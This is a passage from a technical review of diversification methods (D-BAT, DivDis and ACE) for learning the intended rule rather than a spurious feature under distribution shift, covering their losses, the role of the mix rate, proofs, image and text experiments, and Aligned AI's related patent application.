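In the labeled quadrants of the synthetic task, the source data are twice as dense as evenly spread target data, so a sufficiently flexible second model gives the correct label a probability of $2/(2 + \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$ it still predicts the correct label, but with only 67% confidence. Above $\alpha = 2$ it predicts the wrong one. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from one millionth to 1.

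### More classes and more models

With more than two classes, D-BAT picks one class, merges all the others into "not this class", and applies the two-class formula. The chosen class can be the one the first model ranks highest. If the first model gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "cow" 0.2, "camel" 0.7 and "goat" 0.1, the loss is $-\ln(0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.30. The loss would be the same if the second model divided the remaining 0.8 differently between "camel" and "goat".

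When the first model is certain, this loss becomes $-\ln(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the second model's probability for the first model's class. Rosenfeld and Garg object that the function isn't convex and can be small even when the models agree. With 100 classes, for example, if the first model's class is "cow", the second model could give "cow" 2% and every other class slightly less than 1%. Its top answer would still be "cow", but its loss would be only 0.02. They propose a convex alternative that compares the score of the first model's class with the average score of the others. In their experiments, training with this loss produced somewhat more disagreement on average.

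Marchant and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that with more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss together with the source cross-entropy can fail to maximize the gap between target and source disagreement, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions. They propose $-\ln(1 - p_y)$ instead and prove that it avoids this failure. In their experiments, it found the larger gap in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. They say D-BAT lacks such a guarantee, but their loss is algebraically identical to D-BAT's whenever the first model is certain, so the proof covers that case. The proof doesn't remove the 100-class problem in practice, because a loss of 0.02 is small but still above the minimum. The two sets of experiments conflict, so it is unclear which loss finds more disagreement on real data.

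For their multi-class experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues used the class that the new model ranks highest, which saves some computation when there are several earlier models. With this choice, the loss has an odd jump where the new model's top class changes. If the first model is certain and the same nearly undecided model puts 2% on its top class, the loss is 0.02 when their top classes match and 3.91 when they differ, so at low confidence agreement gives a much lower loss. The jump itself does not affect the gradient, which pushes toward disagreement on both sides of it.

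To train a third model, D-BAT freezes the first two and averages the agreement losses with both. (The published pseudocode divides the sum by the number of earlier models minus one, which for the second model would mean dividing by zero. Presumably it should divide by the number of earlier models.)

With two classes, a third model has little to gain from this term. Suppose the first two models confidently contradict each other on a target input. Any answer then agrees with one of them, and the average loss is

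$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln p_3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln (1 - p_3),$$

which is lowest at $p_3 = 0.5$. The penalty therefore pushes the third model toward even odds exactly where the first two disagree, and not toward a third rule. This may help explain why Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two classifiers.

### A theorem for two binary features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simple setting that the second model learns the feature that the first one ignored. Let $C$ and $S$ be two features with values 0 and 1, and let $Y$ be the label. In the source data all three are always equal, and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. The target distribution is uniform over the six combinations of $C$, $S$ and $Y$ that never occur in the source data. The first model has learned $C$, so it gives class 1 a probability equal to $c$, the value of $C$. By Theorem 3.1, the second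 model then gives class 1 a probability equal to $s$, the value of $S$, regardless of $C$.

In the running example, $C$ is the background and $S$ is the animal. The proof goes through the four possible inputs:

| Background $c$ | Animal $s$ | What determines the second model's answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | source label | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | source label | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | disagreement with the first model, which answers 1 | 0 |
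| 0 | 1 | disagreement with the first model, which answers 0 | 1 |

On the two conflicting inputs the first model is certain, so the agreement loss reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[ -\ln P_2(Y{=}0 \mid c{=}1, s{=}0) - \ln P_2(Y{=}1 \mid c{=}0, s{=}1) \bigr].$$

It reaches its minimum of zero when both probabilities are 1. The answers in the last column then equal $s$ in every row.

The theorem's wording doesn't quite match this proof. Of the eight triples $(c, s, y)$, the source data contain two, $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The other six include $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, in which the features agree but the label is wrong. The models never see target labels, so if the target data were drawn uniformly from these six triples, one third of the target inputs would be identical to source inputs. The proof requires the second model to agree with the first with certainty on those inputs, which would make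 the agreement loss infinite. The proof covers only the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so the theorem should describe a target distribution that is uniform over feature pairs absent from the source data.

Under the literal wording, part of the result still holds if the penalty replaces the hard constraint. Each source input has probability 1/2 in the source data and 1/6 in the target data, so by the formula for overlapping inputs, the second model gives the correct label a probability of $3/(3 + \alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is below 3, the second model still labels all four inputs by the animal, although less confidently on the source inputs. When $\alpha$ is above 3, it contradicts the first model on every input, including those in the source data.

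Even in its corrected form, the theorem covers only a table of four inputs and doesn't model training or a preference for easy features. The rules "answer by the animal" and "answer by the background, but reverse the answer when the picture looks unfamiliar" are the same function on those four inputs. They differ on photographs, where the theorem gives no reason to expect a network to learn the first rule. D-BAT still needs target photographs that combine the features in new ways, as Pagliardini and colleagues stress.

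### Why the models take turns

The derivation would also allow both models to learn at once, by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[ L_{\text{source}}(h_1) + L_{\text{source}}(h_2) \bigr] + \alpha\, A_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2).$$

Pagliardini and colleagues tried training the models together with some success, but found that the training was unstable and tended to produce more complicated rules. They illustrate the second problem with points in a plane that either one vertical line or several horizontal lines can separate into two classes. Training in sequence gave a first model with the single vertical line and a second one with a horizontal pattern. Training both models together gave two different boundaries, each more complicated than the vertical line.

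Training in sequence keeps the ERM model, and with it the simplest rule, in the collection. This matters because the user doesn't know in advance which feature is spurious, and the easy one may be right. The second model also learns to disagree with a fixed model, whereas in joint training both models keep changing. The drawback is that the first model can't adjust, so every later model depends on whatever rule ERM happened to find.

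Training order and loss are separate choices. Benoit and colleagues trained classifiers one after another with the DivDis loss, a variant they call DivDis-Seq, to compare the DivDis and D-BAT losses under the same training order.

### Separate networks and their cost

D-BAT also gives each model its own network, which avoids losing features in a fixed extractor. Pagliardini and colleagues object to the fixed extractors used by Teney and colleagues and in a 2018 method by Saito and colleagues. The 2018 method first trains an extractor and two heads on the source labels, then freezes the extractor while the heads learn to disagree on target data.

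The objection is weaker against DivDis, which never freezes its extractor. Pagliardini and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues on paired digits. Two classifiers trained with the penalty failed to capture both digits well, whether they shared a small encoder or worked directly on the pixels. Sharing an encoder therefore can't be the only reason for the failure. Pagliardini and colleagues blame how easily gradients become orthogonal.

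Separate networks take much more storage than heads on a shared network. A ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million parameters below its output layer, and a two-class head adds about 4,100. Two D-BAT models therefore need roughly 47 million parameters, while DivDis with two heads needs about 23.5 million. With five classifiers, D-BAT needs about 118 million, and the DivDis total barely changes. Predicting with all five classifiers takes five network passes in D-BAT and one in DivDis.

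D-BAT also takes more compute to train than DivDis. If a DivDis run takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, training two D-BAT models takes a little over three. The first model takes one, the second takes two because it processes both source and target batches, and computing the first model's predictions on the target data adds a little more. Five models take at least nine. The models must be trained one after another, so additional machines can't shorten the sequence. Pagliardini and colleagues report that training and hyperparameter search on their three larger datasets, Waterbirds, Camelyon17 (tumor detection) and Office-Home (everyday objects), took about two weeks on a V100 graphics processor.

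D-BAT accepts any trained classifier as its first model, so someone who already has an ERM model only needs to train the second. They can add a third later without changing the first two, whereas adding a head to DivDis would normally require retraining the shared network.

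## How often the rules must differ in the unlabeled data

Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" of diversity, based on the quadrant task. They fixed the first classifier at the horizontal boundary and compared all the straight lines that fit the source labels, from horizontal to vertical, as candidates for the second. Maximizing disagreement with the first classifier selected the vertical boundary, the intended rule. Minimizing mutual information, computed with the code from the DivDis paper, selected the diagonal.

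The outcome depends on where the unlabeled points lie. Pagliardini and colleagues placed theirs only in the upper right and lower left quadrants, which contain no labeled points. The horizontal and vertical rules give opposite labels everywhere in these two ambiguous quadrants, so the mix rate is 1. Lee and colleagues spread their target points over the whole square, where the two rules differ on half of the points and the mix rate is 0.5. With confident predictions, each candidate compares with the horizontal boundary as follows:

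| Second boundary | Disagreement, ambiguous quadrants only | Mutual information (nats) | Disagreement, whole square | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal | 0% | 0.693 | 0% | 0.693 |
| diagonal | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.131 |
| vertical | 100% | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |

Mutual information is lowest at the diagonal on the first set of points and at the vertical boundary on the second. Pagliardini and colleagues write that the two rules in the DivDis example predict opposite labels on all the unlabeled data, but this is true only in their own version of the task. Their objection is correct at a mix rate of 1 but doesn't apply at 0.5.

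D-BAT fails on the points that suit DivDis because fitting the source labels is only one term in its training loss, so the second model can give up some source accuracy to disagree more. The table doesn't show this failure because it compares only lines that fit the source labels, and among those the vertical boundary has the most disagreement on both sets of points.

### Proposition 1: each loss has its own mix rate

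Benoit and colleagues prove this for the quadrant task. They compare D-BAT with DivDis-Seq, the version of DivDis that trains one classifier after another, and assume that the first classifier has learned the horizontal rule. The second can be any line through the origin, with either side as class 1, and all predictions are fully confident. Restated in terms of the mix rate, their Proposition 1 gives these second classifiers:

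| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vertical (intended) | diagonal |
| 0.5 | horizontal with the labels reversed | vertical (intended) |

The D-BAT result at a mix rate of 1 follows from the two terms of its loss. The vertical rule contradicts the horizontal one on every unlabeled point, so the agreement loss is zero. The reversed horizontal rule also achieves this, but it mislabels every source point. Only the vertical rule brings both terms to zero, whatever the penalty weight. (The proof mentions only these two candidates. The lines between them also contradict the horizontal rule on every ambiguous point, but each one mislabels some source points, so the conclusion holds.)

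For DivDis-Seq, the target points are symmetric around the origin, so every line assigns half of them to each class. The mutual information is then zero exactly when the two classifiers disagree on half of the target points. A second classifier that fits the source labels agrees with the first throughout the labeled quadrants, so all of the disagreement has to come from the ambiguous points, which make up a share $m$ of the target data. Let $e$ be the share of ambiguous points that the second classifier mislabels. On those points it agrees with the horizontal rule, and on the rest it disagrees. The condition is therefore

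$$m(1 - e) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = 1 - \frac{1}{2m}.$$

The angle of the boundary follows from $e$. In the upper right quadrant, the mislabeled points fill a triangle between the vertical axis and the boundary. If the boundary makes an angle $\beta$ with the horizontal axis, the triangle has an area of $\tfrac{1}{2}\cot\beta$. The quadrant has an area of 1, so this must equal $e$, which gives

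$$\cot \beta = 2 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

| Mix rate | Boundary angle | Ambiguous points mislabeled | Accuracy on the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 1/2 | 75% |
| 0.75 | about 56° | 1/3 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 0 | 100% |

So DivDis-Seq gets worse as the target data become more informative. At a mix rate of 1, every unlabeled point could help distinguish the two rules, yet the second classifier learns the diagonal boundary that ERM found when Lee and colleagues ran this task. Nothing in training would reveal the problem, because the diagonal fits all the source labels and has zero mutual information with the first classifier, so the total loss is as low as it can be.

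The proposition doesn't cover the original DivDis, which trains both heads together. Because neither head is fixed, many pairs of lines can disagree on exactly half of the ambiguous points, such as horizontal and diagonal or diagonal and vertical. At a mix rate of 1, all these pairs have equally low loss. If the heads started near the diagonal and turned away from it at the same pace, they would stop at about 27° and 63°, and the better one would mislabel a quarter of the ambiguous points. When Benoit and colleagues trained the original version, it missed the intended rule at mix rates of both 0.75 and 1, and its boundaries differed from those of DivDis-Seq at both rates.

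### D-BAT when the two rules often agree

At a mix rate of 0.5, half of the target photographs in the running example are ordinary cows on grass and camels on sand. On these photographs, the source loss favors the same answers as the first model, while the agreement loss favors different ones. If the first model uses the background, a second model that disagrees with it everywhere learns the reversed background rule, which is right about the desert cows and wrong about all the ordinary ones. This reversed rule is the "adversary" that Lee and colleagues had in mind when they decided against rewarding plain disagreement.

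In the proof, D-BAT ends at the reversed rule whatever the weight $\alpha$ on the agreement loss. This depends on the assumption of full confidence, because a single target point on which two certain models agree makes the agreement loss infinite. (The same assumption implies a sudden jump to the reversed rule as soon as the target data extend into the labeled quadrants. The proposition instead describes a gradual rotation, which Benoit and colleagues observed in their experiments and attribute to having only some sample points in those quadrants.)

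If the second model can be less than certain, the weight matters. Suppose the non-conflicting part of the target data has the same distribution as the source data. Its density is then $1 - m$ times the source density. If the first model is certain and correct on these inputs, the sum of the source loss and the weighted agreement loss is lowest when the second model gives the correct label a probability of

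$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha(1 - m)}.$$

The second model starts to mislabel ordinary cows when $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(1-m)$. That limit is 2 at a mix rate of 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. Below the limit, an ideal second model would still learn the intended rule, because the desert cows have no source labels to counteract the agreement loss.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn of this conflict when the target data resemble the source data. Disagreeing too strongly may then force the second model into errors, so they recommend a smaller $\alpha$. Their best value was $10^{-4}$ on Waterbirds, where half of the target images contradict the background rule, and $10^{-6}$ on the tumor dataset Camelyon17. At $10^{-4}$ the formula gives the correct label a probability above 99.99%, so the conflict practically disappears. But such a small penalty may also be too weak to move a network away from an easy feature.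 The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that training finds the best possible function.

To check whether the proposition depends on straight boundaries, Benoit and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a neural network of three layers, each 40 units wide. D-BAT found the intended rule only at a mix rate of 1, and at 0.75 and 0.5 its second model misclassified training points. DivDis-Seq again found the intended rule at 0.5, and its boundary turned as the mix rate changed but still fit the source labels. D-BAT's failure is easier for a user to notice because it lowers accuracy on labeled source data.

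### The condition for other pairs of rules

The value of 0.5 for DivDis holds because each rule in the quadrant task assigns half of the points to each class. Daniels and colleagues derive the condition for any two binary rules. They call a loss *proper* if the true pair of rules, here the intended one and the spurious one, achieves its lowest possible value. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of target inputs that the two rules assign to class 1. The DivDis loss is proper only if the mix rate equals

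$$m^{\star} = q_1(1 - q_2) + (1 - q_1)\,q_2.$$

The right-hand side is how often the two rules would disagree if they were independent but kept their actual class frequencies. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only under independence. For two binary rules with known class frequencies, the disagreement rate determines the frequency of every label pair, so a mix rate of $m^{\star}$ also guarantees independence. With more than two classes, a mix rate of $m^{\star}$ does not guarantee independence, because different sets of label-pair frequencies can give the same disagreement rate.

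D-BAT's agreement loss is zero only if the models disagree with certainty on every target input. The true pair therefore reaches the minimum only at a mix rate of 1, regardless of class frequencies.

CelebA-CC provides an unbalanced case. (Daniels and colleagues, like Benoit and colleagues, use this name for a task with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature, with only blond women and non-blond men in the source data. It isn't one of the four attribute pairs that Lee and colleagues introduced under the same name.) At a mix rate of 0.75, 92% of the target portraits show people who aren't blond, and 20% show men. Independence would require a mix rate of

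$$0.92 \times 0.80 + 0.08 \times 0.20 \approx 0.75,$$

so the DivDis condition holds here at 0.75 and not at 0.5. Almost all of the conflicting portraits show non-blond women, with very few blond men. Raising the mix rate therefore also changes the class frequencies, and $m^{\star}$ changes with them. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for several mix rates, both on CelebA-CC and on a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC that merges "follows" and "neither" into one label:

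| Actual mix rate | $m^{\star}$ on CelebA-CC | $m^{\star}$ on two-class MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A small mismatch does little harm. At a mix rate of 0.5 on CelebA-CC, the true pair has mutual information of about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.131 for the horizontal and diagonal rules on the whole square. But a user can't check the condition directly, because computing $m^{\star}$ requires knowing how often the intended rule assigns each class on the unlabeled data.

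Being proper is also a weak guarantee, because a proper loss can be just as low at many useless pairs as at the true one. Daniels and colleagues point out that ERM is trivially proper, since both rules fit the source labels perfectly.

The proofs for DivDis and D-BAT consider only the loss on the target data. Including the source labels shows that some mismatches are worse than others. Suppose the second classifier in the quadrant task had to fit every source label. Below a mix rate of 0.5, there wouldn't be enough ambiguous points for it to disagree with the horizontal rule on half of the target data. The vertical rule would come closest and have the lowest mutual information available, so DivDis-Seq would still find the intended rule. D-BAT would find it at any mix rate above zero, because the vertical rule always disagrees most. In these cases the error comes from letting the penalty override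 the source labels, so a smaller penalty weight might prevent it. Above 0.5, no positive weight makes the vertical boundary the better solution for DivDis-Seq, because the tilted boundary also fits the source labels perfectly and has lower mutual information.

### Varying the mix rate on images

Benoit and colleagues tested these predictions at a range of mix rates on the paired images of MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion, a similar task with coats and dresses. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and measured accuracy on new images in which digit and object were unrelated. They reported the score of the best classifier in each set, which assumes oracle selection.

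D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Below 0.5, all the methods did worse as the target images became more like the source images. At a mix rate of zero, they can do no better than chance, because the digit and the object indicate the same label in every unlabeled image. Daniels and colleagues found the same two best mix rates in results averaged over six datasets.

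These runs used large penalty weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, because Benoit and colleagues wanted to see what happens when the classifiers diversify fully. For D-BAT, a weight of 5 exceeds the limit $1/(1-m)$ at every mix rate below 0.8, so its poor result at 0.5 might reflect only an unsuitable weight. To check, they tried other weights on MNIST-CIFAR and chose the best one for each mix rate, using labeled validation images in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. D-BAT was still best at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis at 0.5.

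Larger values of $\alpha$ generally gave higher accuracy, so lowering $\alpha$ is unlikely to make D-BAT do well at a mix rate of 0.5. A plausible reason is that the digit is so much easier to learn than the vehicle that the second model still relies on the digit under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty makes it disagree with the first model on images that both should label the same way. This evidence comes from a small network trained on an extreme task, and a smaller $\alpha$ may work better where the intended feature is easier to learn.

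On CelebA-CC the differences were much smaller. Benoit and colleagues report average test accuracy at three mix rates:

| Mix rate of the target data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the mix rate that is optimal for it under Proposition 1. Switching to the other method's optimal rate lowered the score by only 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT had no advantage over DivDis-Seq. Including some conflicting portraits in the target data instead of none changed the score by 8 to 13 points, so their presence mattered far more than their exact share.

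The small differences in this test are hard to interpret for two reasons. If the target portraits had the class frequencies that Daniels and colleagues report, the condition for DivDis would hold near 0.75, a value Benoit and colleagues didn't try. Average accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. About 87% of the portraits in the standard CelebA test set show people who aren't blond, so a classifier that never predicted "blond" would score higher on that set than any figure in the table. Worst-group accuracy would show whether the classifiers had learned to recognize blond men.

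Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting target data with a suitable mix rate. Either way, before finding the intended rule, the user must know something about how often it differs from the spurious rule on unlabeled inputs. ACE, by Daniels and colleagues, needs only a lower bound on that frequency.

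## ACE: disagreement on a chosen share of inputs

ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") trains two heads on a shared network, as DivDis does, but pushes them to disagree on only a share of the target inputs. The user sets a lower bound on this share, called the mix rate, such as 0.1 or 0.5. In each batch, ACE finds the inputs on which the heads already disagree most and trains the two heads on opposite labels for them. It ignores the other target inputs, so the heads can still agree on typical images, such as cows on grass.

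### Selecting the inputs

With two classes, the heads can disagree in two ways: head 1 predicts "cow" and head 2 "camel", or the reverse. In its basic form, ACE divides the bound equally between these two patterns. For a batch of 64 target inputs, a bound of 0.5 means 32 inputs with opposite labels, 16 for each pattern.

To choose the 16 inputs for the first pattern, the algorithm multiplies head 1's probability of "cow" by head 2's probability of "camel" on every input in the batch and takes the 16 highest products. It does the same for the reverse pattern. Write $p_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that head $i$ gives label $y$, and $S_{01}$ and $S_{10}$ for the two selected sets of $k$ inputs. The disagreement loss is then

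$$L_{\text{ACE}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in S_{01}} -\ln\bigl( p_1(0 \mid x)\, p_2(1 \mid x) \bigr) + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in S_{10}} -\ln\bigl( p_1(1 \mid x)\, p_2(0 \mid x) \bigr).$$

The full training loss adds $\lambda L_{\text{ACE}}$ to the two heads' cross-entropy on the source labels. Daniels and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each dataset and used values from 1 to 8. The inputs with the highest products also have the lowest losses, so ACE always assigns opposite labels to the inputs where doing so adds the least loss.

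Take four photographs from such a batch, partway through training:

| Photograph | "Cow", head 1 | "Cow", head 2 | Product for cow/camel | Product for camel/cow | ACE loss if selected | D-BAT agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow on sand | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| camel on grass | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not selected | 2.35 |
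| camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not selected | 2.35 |

D-BAT's loss is largest on the two ordinary photographs, which both heads should label the same way. ACE skips them and trains the heads to disagree more on the other two.

With a bound of 0, ACE is ordinary training with two heads. A bound of 1 makes it similar to D-BAT, except that both heads train at the same time.

### Raising the bound during training

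ACE is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions supply labels for unlabeled data. This can reinforce mistakes, and the risk is greatest early in training. Suppose both heads have learned to rely on the background and classify every desert cow as a camel with 95% confidence. The products for a desert cow are then the same as for a camel on sand, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting one over the other.

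The source labels break this tie. A head that starts classifying ordinary camels as "cow" also misclassifies the camels in the labeled source photographs, but no source label prevents it from classifying a desert cow as "cow". The heads can therefore learn opposite labels more easily for desert cows, provided the network can tell these cows apart from camels.

A high bound would force many poor guesses at once, so ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it linearly with each epoch, or pass through the data. Daniels and colleagues trained for five epochs on images and two on text, so the bound rises in only a few steps. In their tests, the schedule improved results substantially for a final bound of 0.5 when the true mix rate was low, and modestly for a final bound of 0.1.

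### When one kind of conflict is rare

Dividing the bound equally makes sense only if both kinds of conflicting input are about equally common. In the hair-and-gender version of CelebA-CC, at a mix rate of 0.5, about 49% of the target portraits show non-blond women and 1% show blond men. A batch of 64 therefore contains about 31 non-blond women and usually at most one blond man. An equal division would still select 16 portraits for each pattern, so about 15 of the 16 selected as blond men would get labels that contradict the true pair of rules.

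For such data, Daniels and colleagues used a variant with a single quota, which takes the 32 strongest disagreements in the batch regardless of direction. They used this variant on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-class version of MultiNLI-CC, and separate quotas on the quadrant task, MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR. When they swapped the variants, results got much worse on both groups of datasets.

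The single quota has a weakness that may explain why it did worse on balanced data. One head could learn to answer "cow" only if both the animal and the background suggest a cow, while the other answers "cow" if either does:

| Photograph | Animal rule | Background rule | "Cow" only if both | "Cow" if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |
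| cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |

The two heads in the last columns fit every source label and disagree on every conflicting photograph, so with a single quota their loss can be as low as that of the true rules. But each head mislabels one of the two kinds of conflicting photograph. Separate quotas rule out this pair because its disagreements all go in the same direction.

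### Confident predictions and joint training

Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE's preference for confident disagreement helps it find sensible boundaries. The loss on a selected input is 1.39 if both heads give even odds, but 0.02 if both give their assigned labels 99% probability. Unlike with DivDis, heads therefore can't achieve a low loss by making uncertain predictions.

This matters most when the target data form clusters with few inputs between them. A boundary through a cluster leaves many inputs close to it, where predictions are uncertain. Moving the boundary into the gap between clusters makes predictions on the selected inputs more confident and puts the rest of the cluster on the same side. Disagreement on a few desert cows can spread this way to all of them.

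Their version of the quadrant task suits this argument well. They placed a tight cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.01, in the middle of each quadrant instead of spreading the points evenly. Almost any boundary then leaves each cluster entirely on one side. Photographs may not separate so neatly, and evenly spread data has no gap for the boundary to move into.

They also present stable joint training as an advantage over D-BAT, where the gradient for one model depends on the other's current predictions. In ACE, the loss on a selected input consists of two ordinary cross-entropies, $-\ln p_1$ and $-\ln p_2$. Each head learns a definite label, and the other head affects it only through the selection and the shared network.

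Joint training also lets both heads move away from a mixture of animal and background, which D-BAT's frozen first model can't do.

### A condition that allows the bound to be too low

Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE is proper, meaning its loss is lowest at the true pair of rules, whenever the bound for each pattern is at most that pattern's true share of the target data. DivDis and D-BAT are each proper at only one mix rate.

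To see why, suppose a batch of 64 contains 20 desert cows and 20 camels on grass, and the algorithm selects 16 inputs for each pattern. If the heads have learned the true rules and are fully confident, all 20 desert cows have a product of 1 for one pattern, as do all 20 camels on grass for the other. The selected inputs therefore have zero loss, the lowest possible value.

If there are only 10 desert cows, the remaining six places go to photographs on which the true rules don't show that pattern of disagreement. The product is then zero and the loss is infinite, so heads that mislabel six ordinary photographs would have a lower disagreement loss than the true rules.

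The proof treats the whole dataset as one batch, but the number of conflicting inputs in a real batch varies. With a bound of 0.5, a true mix rate of exactly 0.5 and both kinds of conflict equally common, about three out of four batches of 64 would contain fewer than 16 inputs of at least one kind. With a single quota of 32 for both kinds together, about 45% of batches would fall short. Most shortages are only a few inputs, but a bound below the true mix rate makes them less common. With a bound of 0.1 and a mix rate of 0.25, ACE selects three inputs per pattern, and each kind of conflict falls short in only about 1% of batches.

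Too much slack is also a problem, because it lets other pairs of rules satisfy the loss. On the quadrant task with evenly spread points, a bound of 0.1 requires disagreement on only a tenth of the square. The horizontal boundary and one tilted by 22° already disagree that much, so their loss can approach zero if their predictions are confident. If the user intended the vertical rule, the better of these two heads labels only 60% of the square correctly.

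Even a perfectly chosen bound allows some wrong pairs of heads. For example, a flexible network could use brightness to assign opposite labels to unfamiliar photographs, with the heads disagreeing in one direction on 16 bright ones and in the other direction on 16 dark ones. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can fit the source data and still disagree because of unrelated features.

### Comparison across mix rates

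Daniels and colleagues compared ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5, named after their bounds, with DivDis, D-BAT and ERM. They used six datasets and mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds. Their main score was the gain over ERM in accuracy on both rules, so a method had to recover both the bird and the background to score well.

ACE beat the earlier methods when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. The bound for ACE 0.5 is too high at mix rates of 0.1 and 0.25. The bound for ACE 0.1 holds throughout but becomes very loose as the mix rate approaches 1. The result therefore supports ACE for users who know roughly how often the rules differ, but it doesn't show that one setting is best at every mix rate.

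Results were more favorable for worst-group accuracy on the intended rule. On Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and two-class MultiNLI-CC, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method across the mix rates, including those below its bound. The proof doesn't predict this, but the schedule may explain it. The bound rises from zero to 0.5 during training, so it passes through values that are valid at a low mix rate. Daniels and colleagues kept the network with the lowest validation loss, which may come from that earlier part of training.

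The main score may also undervalue DivDis. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis recovered the intended rule more accurately than the spurious one. A user who only wants to recognize birds would not be affected by a poor background head, but that head still lowers DivDis's score.

The setup disadvantaged D-BAT. Each of its two models trained with half the batch size and for half the allotted epochs, which means two or three epochs on images. Daniels and colleagues tuned the penalty weights at each dataset's default mix rate, usually near 0.5, and used them at every rate. They report that the best settings varied little, but elsewhere they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate. Their D-BAT weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, whereas Benoit and colleagues used 5 on paired images and found that larger weights generally helped. D-BAT might therefore have done better at a mix rate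 of 1 with a stronger penalty and longer training.

In comparisons outside this set, ACE 0.1 also had lower worst-group accuracy than DivDis on unmodified Waterbirds, and a specialized method beat ACE at detecting tampered measurements.

### Inferring the mix rate from validation loss

A user who doesn't know the mix rate can try several bounds and see when the loss rises. ACE averages its loss over the selected inputs, so the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate.

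Suppose 32 of 64 validation photographs are conflicting, and the heads have learned the true rules with 99% confidence. A bound of 0.5 selects the 32 conflicting photographs, each with a loss of 0.02. A bound of 0.75 selects 48, including 16 ordinary ones on which both heads confidently agree. Each of those 16 has a loss of 4.62, which raises the average over all 48 to 1.55. Retraining with the higher bound could reduce this average only if the heads mislabel ordinary inputs, which training on the source labels discourages.

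Daniels and colleagues tried this on the two paired-image tasks, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. They ran ACE with many combinations of a total bound and a bound for the rarer pattern, then estimated how validation loss varied across them. The loss indicated the mix rate very clearly on the paired images and moderately well on the photographs. Their rule is to choose the highest bound whose loss remains in roughly the lowest 20%. (They describe this cutoff both as a 20th percentile and as 20% of the range of losses, which can select different bounds.)

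They admit that they chose the cutoff ad hoc, using the true mix rates and test performance. Because they tuned it on the same four datasets, they can't show that it would work on other datasets. The search also takes many training runs. If a network finds irrelevant differences between unfamiliar inputs, the loss could stay low beyond the true mix rate, and the user would then choose too high a bound.

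### Aligned AI and the patent application

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, two of the paper's authors, founded Aligned AI, an Oxford company that partly funded the work. In 2023, two years before the paper, the company demonstrated a version of ACE on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent can learn to go right instead of seeking the coin. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported that the ACE agent got the coin 72% of the time when its position changed, compared with 59% for the previous best software. The ACE agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places. Kahn's article doesn't give the training loss, so it's unclear how closely that version matches the one in the paper.

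Gorman told Kahn that a patent for ACE was pending. Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* tracks a US application that Aligned AI filed in April 2023. The application doesn't mention ACE, but its claims cover a loss that rewards heads for disagreeing on a subset of unlabeled inputs, including a subset chosen for maximal disagreement. In January 2026, the patent office issued a non-final rejection of all 20 claims as obvious, which was still the latest step at the end of May.

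## Disagreement that teaches nothing, and what prevents it

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all measure how the heads' answers differ on the target data, but not why they differ. A head can therefore reduce its loss without learning a usable rule. Take the four photographs from the DivDis example, one for each combination of animal and background. Suppose head 1 answers by the background with 90% confidence and the user expects equal numbers of cows and camels. Head 2 then has these options:

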